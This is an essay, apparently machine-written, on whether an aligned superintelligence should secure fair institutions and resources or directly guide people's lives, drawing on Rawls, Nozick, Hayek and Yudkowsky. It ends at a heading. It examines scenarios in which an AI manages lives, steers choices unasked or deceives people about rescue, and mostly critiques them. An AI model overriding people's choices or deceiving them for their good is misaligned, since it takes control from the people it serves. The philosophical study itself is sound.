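# Should an aligned superintelligence provide institutions and resources rather than direct guidance?

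## The decision, the options and the ideas behind them

A superintelligence is an AI system, or group of systems, far more capable than any human in nearly every field. It is aligned if it reliably acts on the values or principles its makers intended. If people ever build an aligned superintelligence, someone will have to specify its role in human life. It could limit itself to general arrangements, such as fair laws, good schools and a decent income for all, and leave people to live as they see fit. Or it could also guide them, by telling them which job to take, warning them against a bad marriage, or making such decisions for them. Political philosophers have long debated a similar choice for governments, and many liberal philosophers have wanted governments to keep to general arrangements. But part of their case rests on how little governments know about the people they govern, and that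 argument would hardly apply to a superintelligence.

No superintelligence existed in December 2026, though the strongest AI models by then outperformed most specialists at many tasks in mathematics and programming. People already ask such models how to live. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found that users sought advice on their own lives in about 6% of sampled conversations, most often about health or work. Newsday reported a poll by Elon University and the Washington Post in which 27% of Americans said they took personal, emotional or social questions to chatbots.

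Two Cambridge philosophers, Price and Vold, distinguish two problems with powerful AI. The "getting started" problem is how to give machines the right aims. The "destination" problem is what people might lose if that succeeds, since machines that behave more ethically than humans might restrict human choices without anyone noticing. Price and Vold wonder whether anyone wants to live in a "well-curated moral zoo". Only the destination problem matters here, because the system is assumed to be well-intentioned and competent. The usual objection to accepting guidance, that the guide may be wrong or have hidden motives, therefore mostly doesn't apply.

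A superintelligence could know every fact about a man's marriage and still face the question of what a marriage is for, on which thoughtful people differ. Calling the system "aligned" doesn't settle how much it should guide people, either. A system that never offers an unasked opinion and one that manages people's schedules could each be perfectly faithful to the principles its makers chose, so it remains an open question which principles they should choose.

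### Four roles for the system

A superintelligence's possible roles range from saying nothing about how people should live to deciding it for them. The table applies four of these roles to a nurse who is thinking of quitting to become a painter.

| Option | What the system does | What the nurse gets |
|---|---|---|
| Provision only | Secures fair institutions and ample resources, and offers no view on how to use them | An income, a place at art school, and no opinion |
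| Provision with advice on request | Does the same, and answers people who ask what they should do | A frank answer, if she asks whether she has the talent |
| Provision with unrequested steering | Does the same, and also tries to influence choices unasked, through warnings, reminders, defaults or persuasion | A message that she will probably regret it, or a nursing contract that renews unless she cancels |
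| Direct management of lives | Makes the choices itself or overrules the person's own | A decision |

Direct management need not begin with force. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) describes a scenario in which a vastly intelligent AI offers people relief from the fatigue of deciding. They accept, and let it choose their dinner, their vote, their partner and their job. Advice on request could lead to this situation. Someone who asks the system about everything and always does as it suggests leads something close to a managed life, even if nobody has ever overruled her.

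In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) argue that AI should actively support human flourishing, and they distinguish help from control by who sets the goals. In "consented guidance", people authorise a system to bring their actions into line with their own higher-order goals. In "technocratic imposition", someone else defines or enforces those goals for them. This is a good test, but it does not match the four options neatly, because a person can consent to being steered. Someone can even ask the system to overrule them next week and change their mind before then.

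### Terms

A conception of the good is a person's view of what makes a life worth living, and the aims that follow from it. A woman who thinks that a life without children is incomplete, and plans her thirties around having them, is acting on her conception of the good. John Rawls (1921–2002), the American philosopher to whom much of this debate responds, held that citizens have the capacity to pursue and revise such a conception, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls*. Revision matters here because a system that served a person's present aims too well might leave her little occasion to rethink them.

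Background conditions are the general rules, institutions and resources within which people pursue their own aims. For example, contract law, public roads and a guaranteed income serve both shopkeepers and monks. Rawls called a society's main institutions, taken together, its basic structure. Direct guidance is influence aimed at what a particular person chooses, ranging from giving them advice to overriding their choice.

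Neutrality is the requirement that power not favour one permissible conception of the good over another. A neutral council, for example, would rent its hall to a church and a chess club on the same terms. Perfectionism is the view that some ways of living are objectively better than others and that public power may promote them. A perfectionist government might subsidise museums because it believes that art improves people's lives. Steven Wall points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* that a subsidy for art coerces nobody, and that some perfectionists believe there are many good but incompatible ways to live.

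Paternalism means interfering with a person's judgment, or substituting for it, for that person's own good. A law that makes motorcyclists wear helmets purely for their own safety is an example. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* (2002), Gerald Dworkin suggests three conditions for calling an act or an omission paternalistic:

1. It interferes with the other person's liberty or autonomy.
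2. The other person has not consented to it.
3. The only reason for it is a belief that it will improve that person's welfare, or otherwise promote their interests, values or good.

Omissions can be paternalistic, and Dworkin treats withholding information that a person has a right to as a clear case of interference. So a system that only provided institutions and resources could still act paternalistically if it hid a flaw in someone's plan that she had a right to hear about, so that she would learn from failing. Managing a person's whole life, on the other hand, could be free of paternalism if she had agreed to it. Paternalism is also distinct from perfectionism, which ranks some ways of life above others. A state can be perfectionist without forcing anyone to do anything, for example by funding museums that people are free to ignore. Making people save for a retirement they themselves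 want is paternalistic, but it doesn't rank one way of life above another.

### Why people go on disagreeing about how to live

Rawls gives the best-known reason for caution about a superintelligence that tries to find out which way of life is best and help everyone into it. In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, Rawls (1997) wrote that a plurality of conflicting but reasonable religious, philosophical and moral doctrines is "the normal result" of free institutions. He called this the fact of reasonable pluralism.

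The argument starts from how hard the deepest questions are. People come to them from different upbringings, classes and occupations, so even those who think honestly and carefully reach different answers. Rawls called these sources of disagreement the burdens of judgment. Where people are free to think, speak and worship, these differences emerge and persist. A ruler could unite a society around a single doctrine only by oppression. Rawls had the Inquisition in mind, but he thought that uniting a society around the secular liberalism of Kant or Mill would require oppression too.

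Rawls calls citizens reasonable when they offer others fair terms of cooperation and keep to them, provided that others do the same. A fanatic who would force his faith on his neighbours adds to pluralism, but not to reasonable pluralism. Rawls was not a sceptic about the good. In his view, a reasonable citizen may be quite sure that she knows the best way to live, but she will not use the law to make others live that way. He concluded that officials may use political power only under a constitution whose essentials all citizens, as free and equal, can reasonably be expected to endorse.

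A superintelligence could probably settle some of this disagreement, because people who disagree about how to live often also disagree about facts, such as whether divorce harms children. Facts are less likely to change what a person has learned to care about from her own experience. Even if the system also knew what people should care about, its knowledge would not pass Rawls's test, which depends on what citizens can accept. A perfectionist might answer that a sufficiently good explainer could win acceptance too, by showing each person the reasons in terms she can follow. That may be so, but it would be difficult to tell explanation from persuasive power. If everyone came to share one view of life after ten years of talking with the same far more intelligent system, nobody would have been oppressed, but it would be odd to call the outcome a free use of human reason.

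Gerald Gaus raised a different objection to Rawls in *Reasonable Pluralism and the Domain of the Political*. He argued that people who reason freely disagree about most political questions as well, and that the points they share are few and highly abstract. One of his examples is that most Americans believe people who work hard deserve more than people who do not, while Rawls apparently did not believe this. If Gaus is right, a superintelligence cannot avoid controversy by providing only institutions and resources, because reasonable people also disagree about which institutions are fair. Rawls partly conceded this by allowing for a family of liberal conceptions of justice and asking only that citizens regard one another's conceptions as at least reasonable. That still leaves a superintelligence with several defensible sets of institutions and no obviously neutral way to choose among them,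 which is a reason to let people choose.

### Why a superintelligence is not a government

Most of the philosophy on neutrality and paternalism is about states, and a superintelligence would differ from a state in ways that matter to the arguments. The first difference is foresight. Wall distinguishes the claim that governments have no right to promote the good from the claim that they will do it badly. A particular government may hold false beliefs about the good, or may damage something like friendship by trying to promote it directly. Sceptics generalise from such cases to all governments. Dworkin describes a similar argument about paternalism. If officials cannot tell the rare cases in which interference does more good than harm from the rest, they should adopt a rule against interfering.

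A superintelligence might well be able to tell. The argument that it should hold back because it is not competent to judge would then lose most of its force. Anyone who still wants restraint needs another reason, perhaps the value of running one's own life or the disrespect in having someone else take over. Foresight also creates a problem for the modest option, because society's basic structure shapes people's goals, attitudes and characters as well as their prospects. If a superintelligence chose a housing policy knowing that it would empty the churches, it could not treat that result as a side effect as easily as a legislature that had not foreseen it.

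A superintelligence could also fit its help to each person. Laws apply to classes of people, so a helmet law binds careful riders as well as reckless ones, while a superintelligence could speak to the reckless ones alone. This would mean less interference overall, but it would also leave less for anyone to inspect. Rawls wanted the principles behind institutions to be public, with nothing hidden from the citizens who live under them. Outsiders would find it very hard to compare or contest a billion private nudges, each tailored to one person.

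Rawls had the imagined parties to his social contract choose principles for a society with moderate scarcity, where resources can cover everyone's basic needs but not all their wishes. Much of the dispute over public money for opera or monasteries is about who pays. If machines made most resources abundant, supporting one way of life would not have to take anything from another. That would weaken one objection to perfectionist subsidies and one excuse for refusing people whose needs are expensive. Some things would stay scarce however much the machines produced, such as seats in parliament and the company of a particular person.

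These differences mostly weaken the case for restraint, but others strengthen it. Rawls thought that staying in one's society does not amount to consenting to its institutions, because most people cannot realistically leave, and escaping the reach of a superintelligence could be harder still. He also placed his strictest limits on the arguments of judges, legislators, officials and candidates for office, and left the "background culture" of associations and media free to recommend any way of life. A superintelligence might belong to both groups, since it resembles a government when it administers courts and incomes, and a priest or a friend when it answers someone who is worried. But the background culture has many voices and no central idea, so a single adviser to all of humanity would be unlike it, even if it never forced anyone to listen.

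### Ana, Ben and Carla

Three invented people show how differently the options can turn out. Ana uses a wheelchair. She can do less than her neighbour on the same income because she spends part of it on equipment and repairs, and a flight of steps keeps her out of a building however much money she has. Her difficulty is with what the system provides, since she has not asked for anyone's views on how to live. The question is whether the system should count people's means, which Rawls called primary goods, or their real opportunities to do and be things, which the economist Amartya Sen called capabilities.

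Ben wants a contemplative life, with few possessions, long silences and no career. More income would do little for him, and a society designed for busy consumers may have nowhere quiet enough. A superintelligence that provided only institutions and resources would suit him if it provided quiet places too. A perfectionist system might decide that he is wasting his gifts and steer him back to work, or decide that he has understood something others have missed and steer them toward a life like his.

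Carla gambles compulsively. If the system only provides resources, a larger income gives her more to lose. Some mornings she wants to stop, and some evenings she wants only to bet again, so a system instructed to respect her choices would still have to decide which ones to respect. If it gave advice only on request, she would get advice in the mornings. If it steered her even when she hadn't asked, it would reach her in the evenings too, and if it managed her affairs directly, it would close her account. She might ask the system at breakfast to lock the account at night, then demand access at midnight.

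## Separating background conditions from steering

Suppose the system let any account holder freeze her own betting account for up to a month, with nobody able to lift the freeze early. This is the lock Carla wants, and it looks like a background condition. If the system instead froze Carla's account on the nights when it expected her to lose control, it would be steering her. Both arrangements might stop the same bets, so the difference must lie in how they work rather than in what happens to her money. A designer who wants a system to provide institutions and resources without steering people needs a test for that difference.

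### Rules like laws of nature

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligence should first work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. This may differ from what they would choose today. He guessed that such a system might then choose a small set of universal background rules rather than optimise every detail of individual lives. People could learn all the rules in a reasonable time, predict their consequences and use them for their own ends.

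He used "rules" to mean apparent behaviours of nature, not legal regulations. His example of a current rule is that people age, weaken and die, and he would have preferred the opposite. So his distinction does not depend on the size of the effect. Abolishing old age would change most lives more than any amount of advice, but it would leave people to decide how to use the extra years.

Yudkowsky nevertheless refused to write these rules into the system at the start. They were complicated and they were guesses, so including them would add work and ways to go wrong. They were only a means to an end, and would matter only if humanity wanted to live under such an arrangement. A system fit to work out what humanity wants should also be able to work out the rules. It is also easier to add rules later than to remove rules built in from the start. His last reason was that they were too much fun to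 speculate about.

Yudkowsky kept to this position in *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008). He pictured a good superintelligence that would set up a world with better rules before "fading into the background, silent as the laws of Nature once were", and would vanish once nobody needed it. But he thought he should not program this in, because designers should not impress their personal values on everyone else. The economist Robin Hanson replied that a wish to carry out humanity's considered choices is still the designer's own wish, and that many people would see imposing it as an act of war. Hanson has a point, since somebody has to choose the starting procedure. For a designer today, Yudkowsky's most useful reason is therefore his worry about removal, which implies that people should be able to repeal the first rules, whatever they are.

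### The extra $250

In *Free to Optimize* (2009), Yudkowsky tried to say exactly what is wrong with too much help. In his example, an immensely powerful AI forecasts that a woman, left alone, will make $999,750. Its goal is for her to have at least $1,000,000, so it gives her $250 and leaves, and she earns the rest just as it predicted. How much of this did she do herself?

Measured by share, she earned 99.975% of the money. But if the AI had foreseen that she would do nothing, it would have given her the whole million, so she would have ended up with $1,000,000 either way. If the AI instead gives her a flat grant of $1,000,000 and leaves her to earn what she can on top, she ends up with $1,999,750. She has earned only about half of that, but every dollar she earned added to her total. Yudkowsky concludes that the flat grant helps her more and constrains her less.

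The table shows what she ends up with under each policy, and under a compromise between them.

| She earns | Top-up to $1,000,000 | $1,000,000, minus 50 cents per dollar earned | Flat grant of $1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| $500,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,250,000 | $1,500,000 |
| $999,750 | $1,000,000 | $1,499,875 | $1,999,750 |
| Slope | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

The slope is how much one more dollar of earnings adds to her final total. If she earns y dollars, the top-up leaves her with $1,000,000 whenever y is below the target, so the slope is 0. The flat grant leaves her with $1,000,000 + y, so the slope is 1.

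Some welfare benefits also have a slope of 0. The slope is 1 minus the withdrawal rate, and at a 100% withdrawal rate a claimant loses a dollar of benefit for every dollar earned. Someone guaranteed $800 a month who finds part-time work paying $500 gets $300 in benefit and still has $800. But a claimant can at least read the rule and look for a job that pays more than $800, whereas the woman with the $250 may never learn that the AI would have covered any shortfall.

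The AI pays in advance, which complicates this. Once it has left, she would have only $250 if she did nothing, so her effort seems to matter as much as ever. Yudkowsky answers with Newcomb's Problem, a puzzle in which a highly reliable predictor decides how much money to put in a box according to what it expects you to choose. In his view, your choice counts as settling what the predictor has already done. The same reasoning applies to the $250 gift, which equals $1,000,000 minus the forecast of her earnings. If each extra dollar she would earn raises the forecast by r dollars, the gift shrinks by r dollars and her total rises by only 1 − r. This slope is 0 for a perfect forecaster, whose r is 1, and 1 for a forecaster that knows only the average earnings in her trade, whose r is 0. A gift paid in advance therefore does the damage only if the AI has both a target and a forecast about her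 in particular.

One reader of the essay objected that her life would still depend on her choices. If she works, she gets a pittance and makes her own fortune, and if she doesn't, she gets a fortune and lives in idleness. This seems right if the system sets only her income, because a slope measures one outcome at a time, and her career, her friendships and what she thinks of herself could still depend on what she does. The worry grows if the system also has a target for each of those.

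*Free to Optimize* describes two ways help can harm. It can be so strong that it breaks the link between a person's choices and a good outcome, as the $250 does. Human helpers seldom do this, because they can't foresee or arrange enough. Help can also seem so reliable that people stop using their own strength, as some heirs do with a hundred million dollars in a trust fund. A flat grant of a million dollars keeps the link intact but could well weaken the motive to work, so a slope of 1 does not guarantee that help is harmless. A superintelligence could try to keep people relying on their own efforts by pretending it would never rescue them. Yudkowsky rejects this, because people want to steer their own lives and not merely believe that they do.

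### Four criteria

Yudkowsky's own suggestion for a less harmful kind of help is a world with improved rules and no meddling gods. Nobody prays to gravity for an exception, because people know that it makes none, so they learn how it works and build aircraft. Together with the $250 case, this suggests four criteria. A provision is a background condition, and not steering, to the extent that it is:

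1. General: it applies to anyone in the situation it describes, and does not single people out.
2. Stable: it stays in place long enough for people to plan around it, and changes only with notice.
3. Understandable: people can learn what will follow from their choices.
4. Not set by predicting individuals: no forecast of what a particular person will do went into it.

The lock that anyone can put on their own account passes all four tests. The midnight freeze fails all four because it singles Carla out, comes and goes, gives her no way to know when it will happen, and depends on a forecast about her. The nurse's contract that renews unless she cancels would pass if automatic renewal were a standard term in every employment contract, but would fail if the system drafted that term for her because it expected her to forget to cancel.

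Another of Yudkowsky's readers pointed out that the economist Friedrich Hayek had reached much the same conclusion decades earlier. In *The Road to Serfdom*, Hayek (1944) described the rule of law as government by rules that the authorities fix and announce in advance, so that people can foresee how officials will use their powers and plan accordingly. He compared governing by such rules to putting up signposts, and governing by direct commands to ordering people which road to take. The content of a rule can even matter less than applying it without exception. For example, it makes no difference whether people drive on the left or the right, as long as they all do the same.

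In *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), Hayek compared laws to laws of nature, as Yudkowsky later did. A man knows that a bonfire on his living-room floor will burn his house down, and that setting fire to his neighbour's house will put him in jail, and he can plan around both facts in the same way. Hayek also thought that laws gradually become commands as they get more specific, and the decision about what to do passes from the person who acts to the person who made the rule. This is a good reason to treat the four criteria as matters of degree.

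A general rule can distinguish between groups of people. Hayek accepted special rules for the blind, or for people above a certain age, if people inside and outside the group both recognise the distinction as justified. If only the insiders favour it, it is a privilege, and if only the outsiders do, it is discrimination. By this standard, a rule that gives a wheelchair to anyone who needs one is general, though Ana's neighbour gets nothing from it. But Hayek rejected policies that aim directly at material equality, because producing the same result for different people means treating them differently. A superintelligence that adjusted everyone's resources until all were equally well off would also bring back the slope of 0, since it would cancel the effect of anything a person did to improve her position.

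A rule can pass all four tests and still be a bad one. The old Scottish Sabbath rules were general, stable and easy to understand, and they did not depend on forecasts about individuals. Hayek admitted that general rules could restrict liberty severely, but he thought this would seldom happen, chiefly because lawmakers have to live under their own laws. That safeguard would be missing with a superintelligence, because a rule such as a ban on Sunday football would not stop it from doing anything it wanted to do.

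### Options that people cannot understand

Understandability is the criterion most at risk from a superintelligence. In a comment on his own essay, Yudkowsky gave modern legal systems a near-total fail on it, and suggested that one person should be able to read the whole law in a month. A reader worried that good rules about human affairs would be too complicated for this, and that living under them would be like living under a fairly friendly alien mind. The reply was that only the rules have to be comprehensible, not the process that produced them. Anything that understands humans well could aim for rules that humans can follow. But another commenter noted that short rules leave hard cases open. Somebody has to settle those cases, and if the superintelligence does it, it regains some discretion.

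The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer raises a deeper challenge in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*. He expects a superintelligence to have options that nobody has thought of and that human concepts fit badly. No human can give an example of such an option, so he imagines humans who serve ants. In one story, the humans are allowed to act only in ways that ants can recognise. When a fungus spreads, they lead infected ants away from the colony, but they can't use an antifungal drug because it is too far beyond an ant's understanding, and many colonies collapse. In another story, the humans are allowed only to pass on information, and they can't explain infectious disease to an ant.

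These stories are a strong argument against requiring people to understand how a measure works, but a weaker one against requiring them to understand what it will do for them. Most people who rely on vaccines know little immunology, but they know what vaccines are for. In a third story, which is harder to answer, a council of humans tries to work out what ants would want if they understood physics, and decides that some would like to travel at nearly the speed of light so that they could watch other colonies develop faster. The ants can't conceive of this well enough to want it or refuse it, so the council ends up choosing for them. Conitzer doubts that the question of what they would want is even meaningful.

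A designer could let the system do incomprehensible things as long as it left a protected core of human life alone. Conitzer applies this idea to the ants as well. The humans treat the ant hill as sacred and fill Mars with laboratories to defend it against disease, meteorites and volcanoes. The ants are safe, but they can never move to another planet, because that would mean altering the hill. Insisting on understandable rules would also deprive people of some benefits, perhaps large ones. The size of the loss depends on how much good teaching could extend human understanding. Conitzer suspects that understanding has limits, since people still have little intuitive grasp of quantum physics a century after its birth. The loss may be worth accepting, because people can't plan around a rule whose effects they can't grasp, however much it benefits them.

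### The problem of foresight

Hayek's account of law depends on lawgivers not knowing who will do what under their laws. He wrote that the most important mark of a formal rule is that nobody knows which people it will help or what ends it will serve. Econlib's *F.A. Hayek* quotes his later wording, that such rules apply to "an unknown and indeterminable number of persons and instances". A superintelligence might know those persons and instances. Suppose it compares two school systems, both general, stable and easy to understand, and foresees that Ben will become a monk under one and an accountant under the other. By choosing either system, it also seems to choose how Ben and everyone else will live.

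Hayek raised this difficulty about governments. He argued that a state that can foresee exactly how each course of action will affect particular people is choosing between their ends, so it can't be impartial. Impartiality, in his view, means having no answer to certain questions, the kind people settle by tossing a coin. He also argued that only individuals fully know their own circumstances. That would no longer hold with a superintelligence, but people would still need to predict its decisions in order to plan. This would be hard if it decided every case on its full circumstances, even if it decided every case well.

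A small rulebook limits how many separate outcomes the system can choose. At 16 hours a day and 250 words a minute, a person can read about 7 million words in a month. Even if the system could choose each word freely from a vocabulary of a million, the book would carry only about 144 million bits. The system could therefore use it to settle at most 144 million yes-or-no choices independently, fewer than one for every fifty people alive, so it could not pick everyone's career this way. But it could choose a rulebook for its effect on a few people, or for a broad pattern such as how many people marry.

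One defence of choosing rules while foreseeing their effects on individuals appeals to intention. Hayek conceded that legislators can foresee short-run effects of even good general laws on particular people, and asked only that these effects not be the guiding consideration. On this view, the system can know what will become of Ben as long as it chooses the schools for their general merits. This works if one school system is clearly better. If the two are equally good, their merits don't settle the choice, and the system might do best to toss a coin. Intention is also hard to observe. A system that cared about good schools and one that preferred accountants to monks could make the same choice and give the same reasons. An aligned system would not lie about its reasons, but people living under its rules would have to trust that it wasn't lying.

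Another defence is that foreseeing a choice is different from making it. A woman may know that her husband will order the fish, but he would still get the steak if he asked for it. Likewise, Ben's life still depends on his decision if, under the chosen rules, he would have become a monk had he decided to. The $250 case shows that we should also ask whether the system would have chosen different rules if it had expected Ben to decide differently. If so, it was adjusting the rules to get a particular result from him. When rules cover billions of people, what the system expects of any one person will almost never change which rules it chooses.

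For people as a group, the answer may be yes. Suppose the system wants a steady population, and sets its housing rules by forecasting how many children people will have under each version. Every couple is free to have as many children as they like, but if couples in general had wanted larger families, the system would have foreseen it and made large houses more expensive. The slope is 1 for each couple but close to 0 for humanity. The four criteria don't rule this out, because the rules are general and don't depend on forecasts about any one person. The fourth criterion should also exclude targets for how people in general will live, while allowing targets for what is available to them, such as clean air or school places. Whether rules should affect all ways of life equally is a separate question of neutrality. Yudkowsky made a related proposal in 2004, that steering humanity into one narrow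 set of futures should require much wider agreement than keeping it out of one.

The most practical answer to the foresight problem is to stop the system from using what it knows about individuals when it chooses the rules. In *Free to Optimize*, the speaker who objects to the top-up would have accepted the same $250 from an AI that had predicted the outcome in less detail. In the formula, a less detailed forecast brings r closer to 0. A procedure would impose on the superintelligence the ignorance that Hayek's legislators could not avoid. The system could use the number of people who use wheelchairs, but not what Ana is likely to do with hers.

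Yudkowsky has another speaker mock this idea, since the woman complains about the algorithm even though she would get the same money and lead the same life. He answers that people sometimes care how a result comes about. Someone who wants a cure for cancer doesn't mind who finds it, but someone who wants to make her own fortune does mind being given one. He adds that the method tends to affect the result, since an AI that wasn't aiming at $1,000,000 would be very unlikely to have handed over exactly $250.

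*Superintelligence and Law* (2026) predicts that AI agents' superhuman information and enforcement powers will both strengthen and undermine institutions based on the rule of law. A system that knows too much about Ben to be impartial in Hayek's sense could still apply a rule to everyone without playing favourites or getting tired. It could also leave the choice of rules to a separate process that receives only statistics and keeps a record people can inspect.

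Somebody would still have to decide which facts are too individual for the system to use. If the system decided, it would know what outcome each choice would lead to, so it would be better for people to publish the list of permitted statistics before the system starts. A system that may not look at individuals will sometimes adopt a rule that ruins someone it could have identified in advance. A guaranteed income would reduce the harm to that person, but exempting them beforehand would require the individual forecasting that the restriction is meant to prevent.

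## Choosing the institutions to secure

A superintelligence could meet all four criteria for background conditions and still run schools that only rich families can afford. Its designer therefore has to decide which institutions it should secure, as well as how its rules should work. Rawls's theory of justice is a natural place to start because it requires much more of institutions than of the people who live under them.

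### Why Rawls starts with institutions

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) treated the basic structure of society as the first thing a theory of justice must judge, because it affects people deeply and from birth. His examples of major institutions include legal protection for freedom of thought, competitive markets, private property and the monogamous family. Children born into different positions under these institutions have different prospects before they have done anything to deserve them. Rawls added in *Justice as Fairness* (2001) that people also fit their ambitions to the means they can realistically expect, and that they develop only a small selection of their potential abilities.

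His other reason is that fair exchanges can slowly make a society unfair. Suppose everyone starts with a just share of property and deals honestly from then on. Over several generations, wealth may still collect in a few hands. The rich can buy better schooling and more political influence, and the poor have to accept whatever terms they are offered. No rule against fraud would prevent this, because nobody has cheated. Rawls concluded that a society also needs rules that keep correcting these background conditions, such as taxes on inheritance and public support for education.

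Rawls compared these rules to the draft in professional basketball, in which the teams that finished lowest choose new players first. The draft keeps the teams evenly matched, so that the games stay worth playing. Rawls did not mention that fans sometimes suspect weak teams of losing on purpose to get a better pick. Any help that shrinks as people do better gives them a similar reason to hold back.

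Rawls proposed two principles for the basic structure, and the second has two parts. In order of priority, they require:

1. Equal basic liberties: everyone has the same claim to a full set of liberties, such as freedom of conscience, speech and association, and the right to vote.
2. Fair equality of opportunity: people with the same talents and the same willingness to use them have the same chances, whether they were born rich or poor.
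3. The difference principle: inequalities of wealth and income must bring the greatest possible benefit to the least advantaged.

The order means that a government may not trade liberties for prosperity. It could not, for example, excuse students from military conscription because educated workers help the economy grow. To illustrate the difference principle, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares imaginary economies by the average income of each group. In one, the poorest group gets 30,000, the middle group 90,000 and the richest 150,000. In another, the same groups get 20,000, 100,000 and 500,000. The difference principle favours the first economy because its poorest group gets more, although the other two groups would do better in the second.

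These principles apply to institutions and not directly to what people do within them. Rawls described a division of labour between rules that keep the basic structure fair from one generation to the next and rules, such as contract law, that govern particular dealings. A shopkeeper who obeys both can pursue her own ends without considering how each sale affects the national distribution of wealth, knowing that other institutions correct the distribution when needed.

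A superintelligence could make the corrections and leave people to run the shops. It could choose the rules while knowing little about individuals. In Rawls's theory, the least advantaged are whoever has the lowest expectations under a given scheme, not particular named people. His legislators work from general facts, and only the officials and judges who apply the laws have access to all the facts. This fits a system that is allowed only statistics when it chooses rules but can look at Ana's circumstances when it decides whether she qualifies for a wheelchair.

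Maintaining institutions would still affect what people value. Rawls wanted institutions to teach citizens to see themselves as free and equal, an idea he thought most of them would never form on their own. He meant this as a view of citizenship, not of life as a whole, but a family that believes in obedience to elders might still see it as a challenge to their way of life.

Abundance creates a deeper difficulty for Rawls's division of labour. Rawls rejected a model of justice in which a stock of goods is allocated among people who had no part in producing them and whose needs and desires are known, because citizens cooperate to produce the things they claim. But if machines produced nearly everything and one system knew what everybody wanted, that model would describe the situation rather well. The system might then try to give each person whatever would do her the most good, which would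 require a view about what makes her life good. Anyone who wants to keep Rawls's division of labour in such a world should defend it by the freedom it gives people, since they would no longer have earned their shares by working together.

### Part of the basic structure, or an agent within it?

Rawls's principles apply to institutions, so it matters whether a superintelligence counts as one. Gabriel (2022), in *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that society's basic structure consists of sociotechnical systems, in which people and technology together produce stable practices. Credit scoring is one example, and it can affect the outcomes it predicts. When a lender labels a borrower a risk and charges her more, she becomes more likely to default.

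Gabriel, a researcher at DeepMind, turns Rawls's two reasons into tests. One is whether a system affects how well background conditions stay fair over time, and the other is whether it profoundly affects people's life chances. He holds that AI used in decisions about parole, welfare and credit meets both. A superintelligence that managed courts, schools and incomes would meet them too.

A superintelligence's conversations with people are a harder case. Gabriel thinks that search and recommendation systems probably affect people profoundly, since they influence what people believe and want, but he is less sure that they matter to background justice. There would be less reason for doubt if one system advised billions of people on their careers and savings, because its advice could shift the distribution of wealth. The table applies his and Rawls's arguments to a superintelligence.

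| | If it is part of the basic structure | If it is an agent acting within it |
|---|---|---|
| What its makers must justify | Its design and use, on grounds that people with different views of life can accept | Mainly that it keeps to just rules |
| What it owes the worst off | As much as any alternative design would do for them | Support for the institutions that protect them |
| Whether it may recommend a way of life | Only on grounds that all can accept | Yes, as a church or a friend may |

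If the system is part of the basic structure, its owner's private goals cannot justify how it treats people. Its developers also have a duty to test it beforehand and to explain its performance in non-technical terms. Ben could demand to know why its income rules favoured people with careers. If the system is only an agent, he could demand little more than he could from an opinionated neighbour. Gabriel argues that even then the system must be compatible with just institutions. He also cites the political theorist Langdon Winner's view that citizens should have a say over any technology with a great enough impact.

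A designer could try to have one system maintain institutions under the stricter standard and others give advice as agents. This would work if the advisers were independent of that system and of one another. If a single superintelligence ran all of these systems, its advice would belong to the basic structure too, because nobody could grow up outside its influence.

### Nozick's framework for utopia

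Robert Nozick (1938–2002), Rawls's colleague at Harvard, thought Rawls gave institutions far too large a role. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he argued that a legitimate state only protects life, liberty, property and contract. It may not redistribute income, make people moral or protect them from themselves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy*, Nozick and Rawls started from the same complaint about utilitarianism, which lets one person's gains outweigh another's losses as if both belonged to a single life. Rawls inferred that principles of justice must be ones that everyone would agree to under fair conditions, while Nozick inferred that nobody may impose sacrifices on some people for the benefit of others, even to make a distribution fairer.

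Nozick hoped that this minimal state would also be a framework for utopia. Since people differ too much for one ideal society to suit them all, they should be free to found many kinds of community, join any that will accept them, and leave. A community can be far stricter than the framework around it. Ben could join one that stays silent until noon, and Carla could move to a town that bans betting. A superintelligence running the framework would keep the peace, enforce agreements and protect the right to leave.

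In *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia*, Ramsahoye (2026) reports that Nozick's idea is close to a consensus among several groups of writers on the long-term future of AI. Ramsahoye also connects it with viatopia, the philosopher William MacAskill's idea of a society in which many moral views can flourish. Nozick's idea is appealing because people can choose to live where they get as much or as little guidance as they want.

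Nozick's most famous argument against Rawls starts with everyone holding exactly the share of wealth that your favourite theory recommends. A million fans then each pay 25 cents to watch the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain, who ends the season $250,000 richer. Wealth no longer follows the original pattern, although everyone was entitled to their money and spent it as they wished. Nozick concluded that nobody can maintain a pattern without continually interfering in people's lives, by stopping such payments or taking the money back.

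Rawls replied that the difference principle applies to public rules, whose effects people can foresee. Chamberlain would know the tax rate before he signed his contract, and the rules would interfere no more continually than familiar taxes do.

A superintelligence could run the upkeep automatically, which would make Rawls's reply easier to carry out but also easier to abandon. With a published tax of 40% on such earnings, Chamberlain would keep $150,000, and nobody would have to watch how the fans spent their quarters. But the system could also monitor everyone's wealth and restore the pattern every night. Chamberlain would then keep nothing, however many people came to see him. This would be the interference that Nozick feared, even if no official were involved. So automatic upkeep answers Nozick's argument only if it applies rules fixed in advance rather than aiming at a particular distribution.

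Making the tax predictable does not answer Nozick's other objection, that the money belongs to Chamberlain. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick* quotes his claim that taxing earnings from labour "is on a par with forced labor", and a predictable tax would still take those earnings. Abundance helps, because an income paid to everyone out of what machines produced would take no hours of anyone's work. But Nozick would let the machines' owners keep the proceeds if they had acquired the machines fairly.

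Rawls would want to limit large fortunes even if nobody were poor, because they can buy political influence. Nozick's framework is weak on this point. Its communities could trade fairly for a century until a handful of them owned all the good land. People in the other communities would then be free to leave but have nowhere to go.

### A child in a closed community

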